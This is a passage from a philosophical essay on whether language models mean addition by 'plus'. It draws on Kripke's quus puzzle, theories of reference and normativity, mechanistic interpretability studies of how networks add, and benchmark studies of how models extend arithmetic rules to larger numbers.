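The remark comes from *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke's book about names, which is separate from his work on the quus puzzle. The book explains how a name comes to stand for one person and not another. Somebody gives the name to its bearer, and other people then pass it on from speaker to speaker. This account assumes that speakers can mean something by their words.

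Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that a model can join such a chain without having any intentions. A person who learns a name needs the intention because she could use the name for an aardvark instead. Once she has learned it, she only has to avoid forming a contrary intention, since people mostly use names without thinking about whom they got them from. The intention serves to keep later uses in line with earlier ones, and a model's design serves the same purpose, because its developers built it to keep using words as the training texts do. Koch extends the argument to words for kinds of things, such as "water", "gold" and "money", but doesn't discuss words for arithmetical operations.

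One difficulty is that models can depart from earlier uses of a name. If a user asks a model to call her aardvark Napoleon, it will, and Millière and Buckner report that models also seem able to introduce new names of their own. Koch could answer that the user has started a new chain of uses. But then something has to determine whether the model's next "Napoleon" belongs to that chain or to the one that goes back to the emperor. The context usually determines this, since the model's design is the same in both cases and so can't. If a person used the name, we would also consider what that person intended.

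Mitchell Green agrees with Koch that the words models produce have meaning, but disagrees with Koch's reason. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Green objects to the claim that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Green argues that models build vectors from statistics, which is not how people appear to learn words. Some of the texts also record people apologising, or describing a beach ball in front of them as red, and a model may be unable to do either. Koch answers both objections fairly in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replying that the claim was about what developers built models to do, not how models do it, and that a person who couldn't see the ball or apologise could still use names.

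Green's alternative uses J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words with sensitivity to their grammar. On this view, if Green says "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, but treats it as a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb, "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings. His argument would apply to "plus" as well as names. Koch answers that a phatic act also requires an intention to utter words of a particular language, since someone whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't said "go". He adds that grammar isn't specific enough to connect a name with its bearer. If he made up the name "Buguhajorishka", and somebody happened to have it, he would not have referred to that person. This second objection seems decisive. Treating "mbwa" as a noun doesn't explain why it refers to dogs and not cats,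 because that depends on how Swahili speakers have used it.

A third view does not rely on the chain. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. The outputs can still be true or false because the designers intended the system to produce true sentences. A thermostat has no intentions, but a reading of 70.3 °F on its display is still right or wrong.

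That is derived meaning, the kind a calculator's display has, and the easiest kind to grant. It explains how the "125" on a screen can be the right answer without implying that the machine has the concept of addition or any standard of correctness of its own. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument has a similar limit, because they ask whether a model's words refer and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

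### Fitting a rule and being answerable to it

Other critics focus on whether anyone can hold models to what they say, more than on what models intend. They draw on Robert Brandom's view that speakers take on commitments by what they say, and that others can ask them to justify those commitments. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that when a person talks with a model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for the model's output, and what the output counts for depends entirely on what people do with it. Fenoglio holds that this would remain true however capable models became.

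The 2026 article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" also denies that models take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, agrees. He thinks a model only simulates making assertions, because its outputs conform to regularities in the way people reason but it doesn't respond to the norms behind them. He also considers whether the model asserts things on someone else's behalf, or whether users make believe that it is asserting something. He proposes calling its outputs "degenerate speech acts".

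The argument depends on Brandom's case against regularism, the view that following a norm is just behaving regularly. His case is close to Kripke's and applies to people as much as to models, so Brandom also appeals to social practice to explain norms. The critics therefore have to show that models don't take part in that practice, not just that their outputs come from statistics.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) draw a more favourable conclusion from Brandom's work. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, they argue that his account of meaning suits language models, partly because it doesn't start from a relation between words and things. Both sides could be right, since a model may learn from text which sentences follow from which and still not be committed to any of them.

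Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, look for a middle position. They distinguish following a rule one could state, following a rule without knowing it, and merely behaving as if one followed a rule, as the Earth does when it "obeys" the law of gravity. On Paul Horwich's theory, a word's meaning comes from an ideal law that explains its use, and a model trained on so much text seems to use most words in accordance with such laws. To distinguish this use of words from the Earth's behaviour, they consider whether the speaker can correct herself, and they think models do badly at this because they revise an answer only when someone prompts them to.

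Models that write out their reasoning before they answer now often notice and correct mistakes without prompting. But self-correction is a less useful test than it seems. If a model gives 115 as the sum of 68 and 57, checks its working and changes the answer to 125, we call this a correction because we assume that it was supposed to add. If it was supposed to add without carrying the 1, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

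### Is a model a member or only treated as one?

Children learn addition partly because somebody marks their sums, and posttraining does something similar to a model. For John McDowell and Alexander Miller, training is how a person enters a practice. But training alone isn't enough, since the parrot in Hannah Ginsborg's example can learn to say "green" at the right times. A child whose teacher marks a sum wrong can ask why, and occasionally she can show that the teacher made the mistake. In posttraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's settings, and the model has no chance to object. This may be enough to give the model's internal states a purpose, as selection does, but it doesn't make the model one of those who judge whether an answer is right.

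A model takes a larger part in these practices when someone challenges it in conversation. Suppose it answers that 68 sheep and 57 sheep make 115 sheep, and a user points out the missed carry. It will usually call that answer a mistake and give 125, which looks like withdrawing a commitment. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried a harder case, using a short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He had the model restate its position in more moral language, then told it to suppose that research had contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it didn't clearly retract its earlier claims. Muhammad concludes that its explanations are tools for people's reasoning and "not yet unambiguous participants in it". One answer from one model is weak evidence, and many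 people also don't clearly retract what they have said.

A better test would vary the challenge. If the model gives up 115 when someone mentions the carry, but also gives up 125 when someone merely insists that it is wrong, it is responding to pressure and not to reasons. Testers could also check whether the model corrects conclusions it drew from a withdrawn answer. If it had used 115 to work out how much feed the farmer needs, it should change that figure without being told. They could also give it a user's faulty sum and see whether it objects, and whether it keeps objecting when the user offers a bad excuse. Good results would show that the model's answers depend on reasons much as a competent speaker's do.

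Even then, a model's commitments might not last. Koch notes that most models don't learn from their chats, so a model that picks up a name in one conversation won't have it in the next. The same is true of a promise. This makes a model an odd partner in a practice that relies on people standing by what they said. But a person who lost her memory every night could still mean addition by "plus" during the day.

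Users also hold models to standards, for example by complaining about a wrong sum. Fenoglio would say that this doesn't make the model accountable. If a shop's chatbot adds up a bill wrongly, the customer will want the money back from the shop. That is a good reason not to let companies blame their software. But who has to pay for a mistake isn't a good test of whether the speaker meant anything, since a child who says that 68 + 57 is 115 has made her own mistake, even though her parents pay for what she breaks.

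Fenoglio's claim that only the receiver enforces correctness also looks doubtful now that models mark students' work and developers use some models to grade the replies of others. He can answer that these marks count only because people let them count. On his account, a system can undertake a commitment only if it has a place in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another, and no behaviour could prove that it has such a place. He leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system.

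This protects the claim from any new result about what models can do, but it also weakens it. A footballer becomes the goalkeeper because the team puts him in goal, however good or bad he is at saving shots. If membership of a linguistic practice works the same way, it depends on being treated as a member in the right way, and models are outside the practice only because of how people currently treat them. But a team can give the position only to someone who can play at all. If a system likewise needs certain abilities before people can give it a place in the practice, then evidence about its abilities does matter.

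On Kripke's sceptical solution, people may say that a model means addition by "plus" if its answers agree with theirs often enough, and there is no further fact about membership in their community for them to get right or wrong. Agreement is not enough for Miller, who requires an intention that concerns addition, or for Claudine Verheggen, who requires an awareness that one might be mistaken. A model can write "I may be wrong" simply because people often write it. Better evidence of this awareness would be that the model internally tracks how likely its answer is to be wrong, and that this affects when it checks its work.

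### Does borrowing "plus" rule out quus?

If a model does borrow the word "plus" from the people who wrote its training text, that would explain why a consistent mistake is still a mistake, which simpler theories could not do. Smith, who never carries, is wrong when he says that 19 + 19 is 28 if his word "plus" means what it means in his community. A model that always answered 28 would be wrong for the same reason, even though its dispositions perfectly fit addition without carrying.

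A model's words would still need to get their meaning from the right practice. In the programming language Python, the plus sign adds numbers but joins pieces of text, so "68" + "57" gives "6857". Both uses appear in the text that models learn from. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, and that this may make some of its words indeterminate. They think the same happens with people, to a lesser extent. The user's question will often determine which practice applies. If she is doing her accounts, 125 is the right answer by her own standard.

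Borrowing a word's meaning from a community provides only the meaning the community already has, so Simon Blackburn's objection that a whole community could be quadding still applies. A person who can't tell elms from beeches can rely on experts who can, but relying on mathematicians for the meaning of "plus" still leaves this problem, because they too have done only finitely many sums.

Kripke's account of names doesn't help here, because no chain of uses leads back to addition in the way that a chain of uses of "Peano" leads back to a man. Someone could try to introduce "plus" as the name of the function that a sample of sums illustrates, much as Kripke suggested that people might have introduced "gold" as the word for the substance that certain items are made of. But every sample of sums illustrates endlessly many quus-like functions as well as addition. To pick out addition, we would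 have to say, as David Lewis did, that it is the natural function among them, and then naturalness would determine what "plus" refers to, rather than the borrowing of the word from earlier speakers.

Koch says that developers build models to apply words in the same way as the training texts do, but he too leaves open what counts as the same way. Wittgenstein's pupil, told to keep adding 2, wrote 1004 after 1000 and said that he was going on in the same way. Green and Koch disagree about whether models resemble people closely enough for Koch's claim to be true, but the sceptic asks what would make any new use of a word, by a person or a model, the same as earlier uses.

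Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and that the statistics of the text were unchanged. A model would plausibly end up with the same settings and outputs. They use the case to argue that models are sensitive only to the statistics of text, not to whether it is intelligible. If English* instead differed from English only in that "plus" meant a quus-like function, with a cut-off higher than any number anyone will ever use, the two communities could write the same books, word for word, and nothing in the model would show which community it had learned from.

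Externalists can accept this because they already think two speakers can be alike inside and mean different things. In Hilary Putnam's example, the lakes and rivers of Twin Earth contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O, so people there mean something different by "water". But the two liquids differ, whether or not anyone has noticed. If one community adds and the other quadds, there should be some difference between them too. Yet their sums, corrections and lessons are all the same, so a child who grew up among speakers of English* would learn to calculate exactly as an English child does.

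## What does the inside of a trained network show about its rule?

Kripke's sceptic grants the speaker complete access to her own physical history. Nobody has that access in practice, because a living brain can't be read in full. Developers can get much closer to it with a neural network, since they can list all its internal settings, called weights, and record what each part does during a sum.

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's puzzle to argue that a model based solely on finitely many past uses can't capture what "plus" means. But training produces a mechanism that also responds to sums that weren't in the training data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's mechanism from its weights and activity, and they have often used addition as a test case.

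### A clock with 113 hours

One of the best-understood networks is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add modulo 113, as on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112. Since 68 + 57 is 125, which is 12 more than a full turn, the answer is 12. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

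The network adds by turning numbers into angles. Imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced positions. To place a number on it, count 14 positions for each unit, going round as many times as necessary. The number 68 lands on position 48, and 57 lands on position 7. Adding the two turns gives position 55, which is where 12 lands. The network uses five dials of this kind, which count 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions for each unit. It works in four steps:

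1. For each input number, it produces the sine and cosine of the number's angle on each dial.
2. It combines these using two rules from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. It now has the sine and cosine of the sum's angle.
3. It scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112 by how close c is to the sum on each dial. For inputs a and b, the score from a dial that counts k positions per unit is proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the right answer.
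4. It adds up the scores from the five dials and gives the answer with the highest total.

One dial would not be enough in practice, because it places some wrong answers right next to the correct one. The table shows two of the dials for 68 and 57. The last column gives the total score if all five dials count equally.

| Number | Position on the 14 dial | Position on the 35 dial | Total score as an answer |
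|---|---|---|---|
| 68 (input) | 48 | 7 | |
| 57 (input) | 7 | 74 | |
| 12 | 55 | 81 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 54 | 22 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 70 | 62 | −0.4 |

On the 14 dial, 20 is almost as good an answer as 12. On the 35 dial, it is on nearly the opposite side.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by comparing it with the network's activity and by altering the network. Of the 512 neurons (simple units that each output one number) in the main processing layer, 433 varied with the inputs largely as expected from a single dial. Replacing those neurons' activity with values from the corresponding formulas did not change the network's accuracy. The network's error rose sharply when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five. These alterations are better evidence than a good fit alone, because a pattern can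 be present in a network without affecting its output.

After about 1,400 passes through its training examples, the network had memorised them but still did badly on the other pairs. At that stage it was computing a quus-like function, which agreed with modular addition on about 3,800 pairs and mostly differed from it on the rest. The dials developed over the next 8,000 passes, and soon afterwards the network got nearly all the other pairs right.

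*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a philosophical paper from 2025, describes this change as going "from rote memorization to principled understanding". The paper is right that the mechanism changed, but the sceptic can accept that too, because the change doesn't show that the network's early answers to new pairs were mistakes.

### Checking every sum

The finitude problem doesn't arise for this network's 12,769 input pairs, because anyone with its weights can test them all, whereas nobody can test a person on every sum. If the network had quadded, it would have answered 5 for 68 and 57, and for thousands of other pairs. There are 113 to the power of 12,769 possible tables of answers, and a complete test rules out all but one.

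The quus problem remains for numbers the network can't take as input. It has 113 number inputs and no way to receive 113 or 200. Nothing in the network represents 200, though we could say that its rule would put 200 where it puts 87, since they are 113 apart. To handle 200, someone would have to add an input with new weights, and the existing weights don't determine what those should be. The sceptic can also define a function that matches the table today and departs from it tomorrow.

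A complete table also doesn't solve the error problem. In *Assign and Add* (2026), researchers isolated the part of another network that does modular addition and ran it on every pair of constants. Its answers matched modular addition for 99.94 per cent of the pairs, but the table of answers doesn't show that the rest were mistakes.

### How language models add

A language model can receive far more sums than anyone could test, so its mechanism has to provide some of the evidence about its rule that exhaustive testing provided for the small network. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, extra training on sums of numbers up to 260. It then got 99.74 per cent of the sums in a separate test set right.

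They found that the model combined two kinds of information. Some of its internal features change slowly as numbers increase and indicate roughly how large the answer is. Others repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers and indicate remainders, such as whether the answer is even. For 15 + 93, the slow features give more weight to numbers near 108, and the repeating ones distinguish 108 from its neighbours. These are called Fourier features, after the mathematician who showed how to build complicated curves out of regular waves.

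Accuracy fell to 6 per cent when Zhou and colleagues filtered out the slow features throughout the model, and to 27 per cent when they filtered out the fast ones instead. Filtering only certain layers produced the expected errors. Without slow features in the layers that do most of the estimating, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast features in the layers that do most of the remainder calculations, its answers were off by less than 6.

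Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that had no extra training in arithmetic. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B 98 per cent. All three represented a number by its place on a line and on four dials, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a dial together make a helix, the shape of a spring. The researchers propose that the models add by turning these dials, much as the small network does.

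To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on one sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the helix value for another number. This raised the model's score for the answer that the other number would give. The largest effect was 86 per cent of that from transplanting the whole internal state. So the helix contains most of what the model uses about the number. But the researchers could not isolate the step that turns the helices for the two inputs into a helix for the sum, and their account fitted Llama less well than GPT-J.

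### One procedure or many rules of thumb?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also examined GPT-J and Pythia, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. In the smaller Llama model, they identified a circuit (a subset of the network's parts that does a particular job) that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

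The researchers could match 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules of thumb. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180. Another might respond because the first number is even. No single neuron gives the answer, but many raise the score of 158 a little, so it ends up with the highest total. Switching off the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and usually reduced accuracy on other sums by less. The researchers conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

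The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that boosts answers ending in 8 implements a rule of thumb, but it could also be one part of a dial that repeats every 10 numbers. The accounts differ on whether the parts add up to a single procedure, and the best place to look for one is the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The evidence so far favours a mixture, especially in the Llama models.

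In 2025, Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does arithmetic. According to a blogger's review of the study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model used learned rules of thumb and features that work like entries in a lookup table. One of these features responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5, as in 36 + 59 = 95. It would be just as useful for numbers with a hundred digits, since their last digits add in the same way, but it doesn't help determine the other digits.

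### Months, weekdays and ordinary sums

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same machinery for addition problems that aren't written as sums. When asked which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have counted six places around it.

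The evidence comes from copying part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When the state from "6 + 8 =" was copied into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When the state from "six months after August" was copied into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14 rather than "February", which suggests that it had only a number at this point.

The researchers traced much of the adding to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in one layer. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums of numbers up to 100 from 95 to 24 per cent. When the researchers instead switched off all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy was still 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers.

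*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats this as an example of the internal organisation that claims about understanding are really about, but it goes too far in adding that the machinery "can handle any kind of addition". Most of the sums that the 28 neurons could not do without help involved two large numbers, even though these were no larger than 100. The transplanted states also had a side effect that the researchers call an echo, in which a state for 14 also raised the score of 114. This makes sense if the state records where the answer is on each dial. 14 and 114 are in the same place on a dial that repeats every 100 numbers, and on all the smaller ones, so the model needs something else to tell them apart.

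The table sets out what these mechanisms suggest about larger numbers.

| Study | Sums studied | Proposed mechanism | Larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | All pairs from 0 to 112, modulo 113 | Five dials | The network can't receive them |
| Zhou and colleagues | Numbers up to 260 | An estimate of size, plus remainders | Above 520, the model has to split a number into several tokens |
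| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Numbers up to 99 | A line and four dials | GPT-J represents numbers from 100 up differently |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Numbers and answers up to 1,000 | Many rules of thumb | A rule for results from 150 to 180 doesn't apply |
| Feucht and colleagues | Numbers up to 100 | Groups of neurons that work like dials | The dials can't tell 14 from 114 |

The researchers all studied numbers that the model receives as single tokens. A model that receives a long number in pieces has to line the pieces up before it can add them, which is a different task. The models studied are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of other sizes may learn other algorithms. So none of these results shows how a leading model adds two twenty-digit numbers.

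### One network, thousands of explanations

Another difficulty is that several explanations may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two inner layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, which differed in the logical operations they assigned to its neurons.

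One reading might have the network check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another might have it check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both procedures compute XOR. The researchers also started with two candidate procedures and looked for them in the network. They found both by the usual test, in 159 places altogether. That count excludes readings that merely swap 0 and 1, a swap that turns an AND gate into an OR gate.

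The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median was 38 circuit readings for networks with inner layers of two neurons and 910,000 for those with layers of five. The number fell as the network had to learn more functions at once, but it stopped falling after four functions.

These rival explanations predict the same outputs for all four possible inputs and differ about how the network gets them, so they are not quus hypotheses. Different procedures often compute the same function. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that some small transformers learn addition on a clock face using the "Pizza" algorithm instead of the "Clock" algorithm. Likewise, two people can both add correctly though one uses columns and the other an abacus.

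Rival explanations become a problem when someone uses one to say which rule the network follows in new cases. Suppose one explanation is that a model adds column by column, and another is that it combines rules of thumb that work up to 1,000. Both fit the same answers to small sums, but they suggest different standards of correctness for large ones. If both fit the model's insides equally well, we haven't learned which standard it has by looking inside. We can still find out what it will answer by running it on any input it accepts.

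Better tests can remove some of the rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example in which two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two are the same size. But if the input is 1 and we set A to 0, the real system still gives 1 because of B, while the circuit with only A gives 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both parts. In a large network, a part may act as a backup only in certain contexts, and nobody knows how to find a set of changes that would rule out every wrong circuit.

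More recent results are mixed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), researchers tested every subset of a chosen group of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A confident answer to an easy sum may therefore have a clearer explanation than a guess. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on a family of tasks, including modular addition, in which networks trained from different random starting points consistently learned the same algorithm but represented the problem differently.

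Other results suggest that part of the variety comes from the researchers' methods. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the data or search settings produced very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the only change is to use other examples of the same concept. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the same mechanism can always be described in other coordinates, but the differences between circuits seem to go beyond description. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found by varying seven reasonable choices of method did not work as substitutes for one another.

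Méloux and colleagues ask whether any of this matters, since an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a network. That is a sensible attitude for an engineer. Someone who wants the mechanism to constitute meaning can't adopt it so easily, because she needs the mechanism itself, and not just our most convenient description of it, to favour one rule.

### Does the mechanism say which answers are mistakes?

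Looking inside a network can refute a particular quus hypothesis, just as opening a calculator can show that no part of it checks for a cut-off of 57. GPT-J treats numbers differently from 100 onwards. Testers can use this to decide where to look, but it doesn't mean that GPT-J computes quus instead of plus.

An incomplete explanation weakens the refutation. Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens in the model. When its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, they saw no sign of a real calculation, but they wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they couldn't rule out computations their method had missed. A part of the model that acted only on rare inputs would be especially easy to miss.

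We can also use a mechanism to predict what wrong answers will look like. When GPT-J gives a wrong number for a sum, the number is 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the last stage, where the model turns its internal sum into a written number. Many neurons there raise the scores of every tenth number, so for 68 + 57, 115 and 135 get high scores along with 125. If GPT-J answered 115, we would naturally suppose that it had forgotten to carry, like Smith. But sums that need a carry weren't especially common among the answers that were 10 too low, as they should be if carrying were the problem.

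So Smith and GPT-J can both answer 115 for quite different reasons, and we can tell those reasons apart by looking inside. We can also predict that GPT-J will sometimes be wrong by 10 on sums with nothing to carry, where Smith would be right. But calling these answers wrong assumes that GPT-J is supposed to add.

Perhaps we could find the standard by separating a network's main mechanism from whatever interferes with it. In the modulo 113 network, the five dials produce nearly all of the output, and removing the rest reduces the error. The right answer might then be whatever the dials would give on their own. This is like Warren's appeal to normal conditions, except that the interference is inside the network, where we can measure it. The approach handles occasional slips well, but it fails when the main mechanism is itself at fault, as it seems to be in GPT-J's last stage. It would also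 have given odd results early in training, when the network's main mechanism was memory. And Nanda and colleagues measured the error against addition modulo 113, so the drop in error can't be what makes addition the standard.

When Llama answered a question about months incorrectly, as it might when asked which month is twenty months after October, the researchers copied its internal state into an ordinary sum. In 63 per cent of these tests, the model then gave the correct total, which is 30 in this example. It seems to have added correctly and then gone wrong in converting 30 to June. Jackman's holism needs this sort of conflict, in which one part of a system counts against another. Smith's written sums conflict with his marbles in a similar way, but in Llama we can find where the two parts separate.

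Even so, finding a conflict inside the network doesn't show which part is right. We say the adding was right and the conversion wrong because we know the answer is June. That standard comes from the task, not the wiring, as it did with the chip in the shopkeeper's till.

Facts about the mechanism are more useful when combined with a theory that already supplies a standard. On the theory that training gives a network purposes, it matters whether the network stores separate answers or has a general way of working them out. We can use interpretability to find out, and the network seems to do something in between. A dial that repeats every 10 numbers survived training because it helped get last digits right, and it can do the same job for larger numbers. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 survived because of how it handled results in that range.

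If so, the standard may cover only part of a sum. When such a model adds two numbers much larger than any in its training data, a wrong last digit could be a mistake by the standard set in training, even though training set no standard for the other digits. We would have to appeal to naturalness again to rule out a dial whose function is limited to numbers below some size, but this time for a much simpler rule than addition.

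## How well do language models extend a rule to new cases?

Barman and colleagues think Kripke's puzzle reveals a weakness in how developers test language models. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, is finite, so even a perfect score fits infinitely many quus-like functions as well as the intended one. Adding harder questions doesn't solve this, because the larger set is still finite. They also suspect that many tests of distribution shift (a difference between training cases and test cases) stay too close to the training data to reveal much.

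An October 2026 study proposes testing three abilities separately: forming a general rule from an example, applying a rule to new values, and repeating a step as often as a problem requires. The models in the study are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and are well behind the leading models. The researchers also switched off the written reasoning that the Qwen3 models can do before answering.

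### Forming a rule and applying it

The main test uses 214 pairs of school word problems. In one pair, Janet's farm produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model is given a = 16, b = 3, c = 4 and d = 2, and has to write a formula for her income, (a − b − c) × d. Then it gets its own formula back with a new problem of the same form, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 53 and 89, and sells the rest for $17 each. The right answer is (347 − 53 − 89) × 17 = 3,485. For comparison, the model also gets the second problem without a formula.

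Qwen3-32B solved 91.6 per cent of the new problems directly, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90.2 per cent. When the models had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent respectively, a difference that mostly would not show up in a benchmark of direct answers.

The researchers then enlarged the quantities, so that the largest number in each new problem had 13 digits. Scores with the formula fell to 43.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 30.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The formulas were about as good as before, since they came from the same problems, so the lower scores don't show a failure to extend a rule. Qwen3-32B mostly had the right calculation and got the arithmetic wrong. It had the right formula for 191 problems, and answered 181 of these correctly with the original quantities but only 90 with the enlarged ones. Using the formula didn't cause the low score, because the model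 scored 36.4 per cent when it answered the enlarged problems directly, and 45.3 per cent when the researchers told it which quantity was which.

A simpler test used 190 addition and subtraction problems. Qwen3-8B gave the right number for 90.0 per cent of them and the right formula for 64.7 per cent. This gap may overstate the difference in ability, because the marking required an exact match and could reject a correct formula written differently. Some of the smallest models did better on formulas than on numbers after seeing five examples.

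In the geometry test, the researchers stated the rule, asked 500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether three points lie on a line, and checked the working behind every right answer. Llama 3.1 70B answered 80.0 per cent of the questions correctly, and 69.0 per cent correctly with sound working. For OLMo 2 32B, the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 per cent. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0 per cent correctly, and nearly all of those answers had sound working. Since guessing would be right half the time, a correct answer alone is poor evidence that a model applied the rule.

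Some questions kept the same rule but gave each point more coordinates, from 4 up to 4,096. Llama's score fell from 95 to 55 per cent and OLMo's from 55 to 5 per cent. The paper describes these as scores for the final answer alone, but it also reports that OLMo's final-answer score stayed at 50 per cent throughout, so the falling scores must count only right answers with sound working. There were only 20 questions for each number of coordinates.

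### Repeating a step

To test repetition, Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for adding two numbers of equal length. The models had to add the last digit of each number and any carry, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, remove the last digits, and repeat until no digits were left. They also had to write down their progress after each step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right at 5 digits and 39 of 100 at 35 digits. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82 correct sums to 0.

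Correct answers rarely came from the rule. For 5-digit additions, the paper counts only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums as correctly executed, and its appendix suggests there may have been fewer. Given 55,900 + 40,560, the model put a 0 at the front of the answer at every step, so its working led to 100,000, but it then gave the right answer, 96,460. Across all lengths up to 50 digits, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its working.

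The researchers conclude that a correct sum doesn't show that a model applied the rule. They are right, but if Qwen3-32B got most of its answers in some other way, the fall from 90 to 39 also doesn't measure how well it repeats the rule. Similarly, a student told to use an unfamiliar method may do the sum in her head and fill in the steps badly, and we would conclude that she hadn't learned the method, not that she couldn't add.

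### The strongest models

On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 100 sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and 120 products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The models in the table could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, including both reasoning and answer. The first three columns of results show how many sums each model got right out of 20.

| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits | All 220 problems |
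|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 19 | 18 | 2 | 199 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 121 |

The three leading models got every product right and every sum of up to 100 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol gave three wrong totals in 100 sums with 28,800 columns in total. Few people could do as well on paper. So the October study's low scores on 35-digit sums reflect the models it tested, not a limit on language models in general.

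Much of the difference comes from whether a model writes out its reasoning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a value between −99 and 99, and had them keep a running total as the words came up. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps at once. R1, the version that reasons in writing, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

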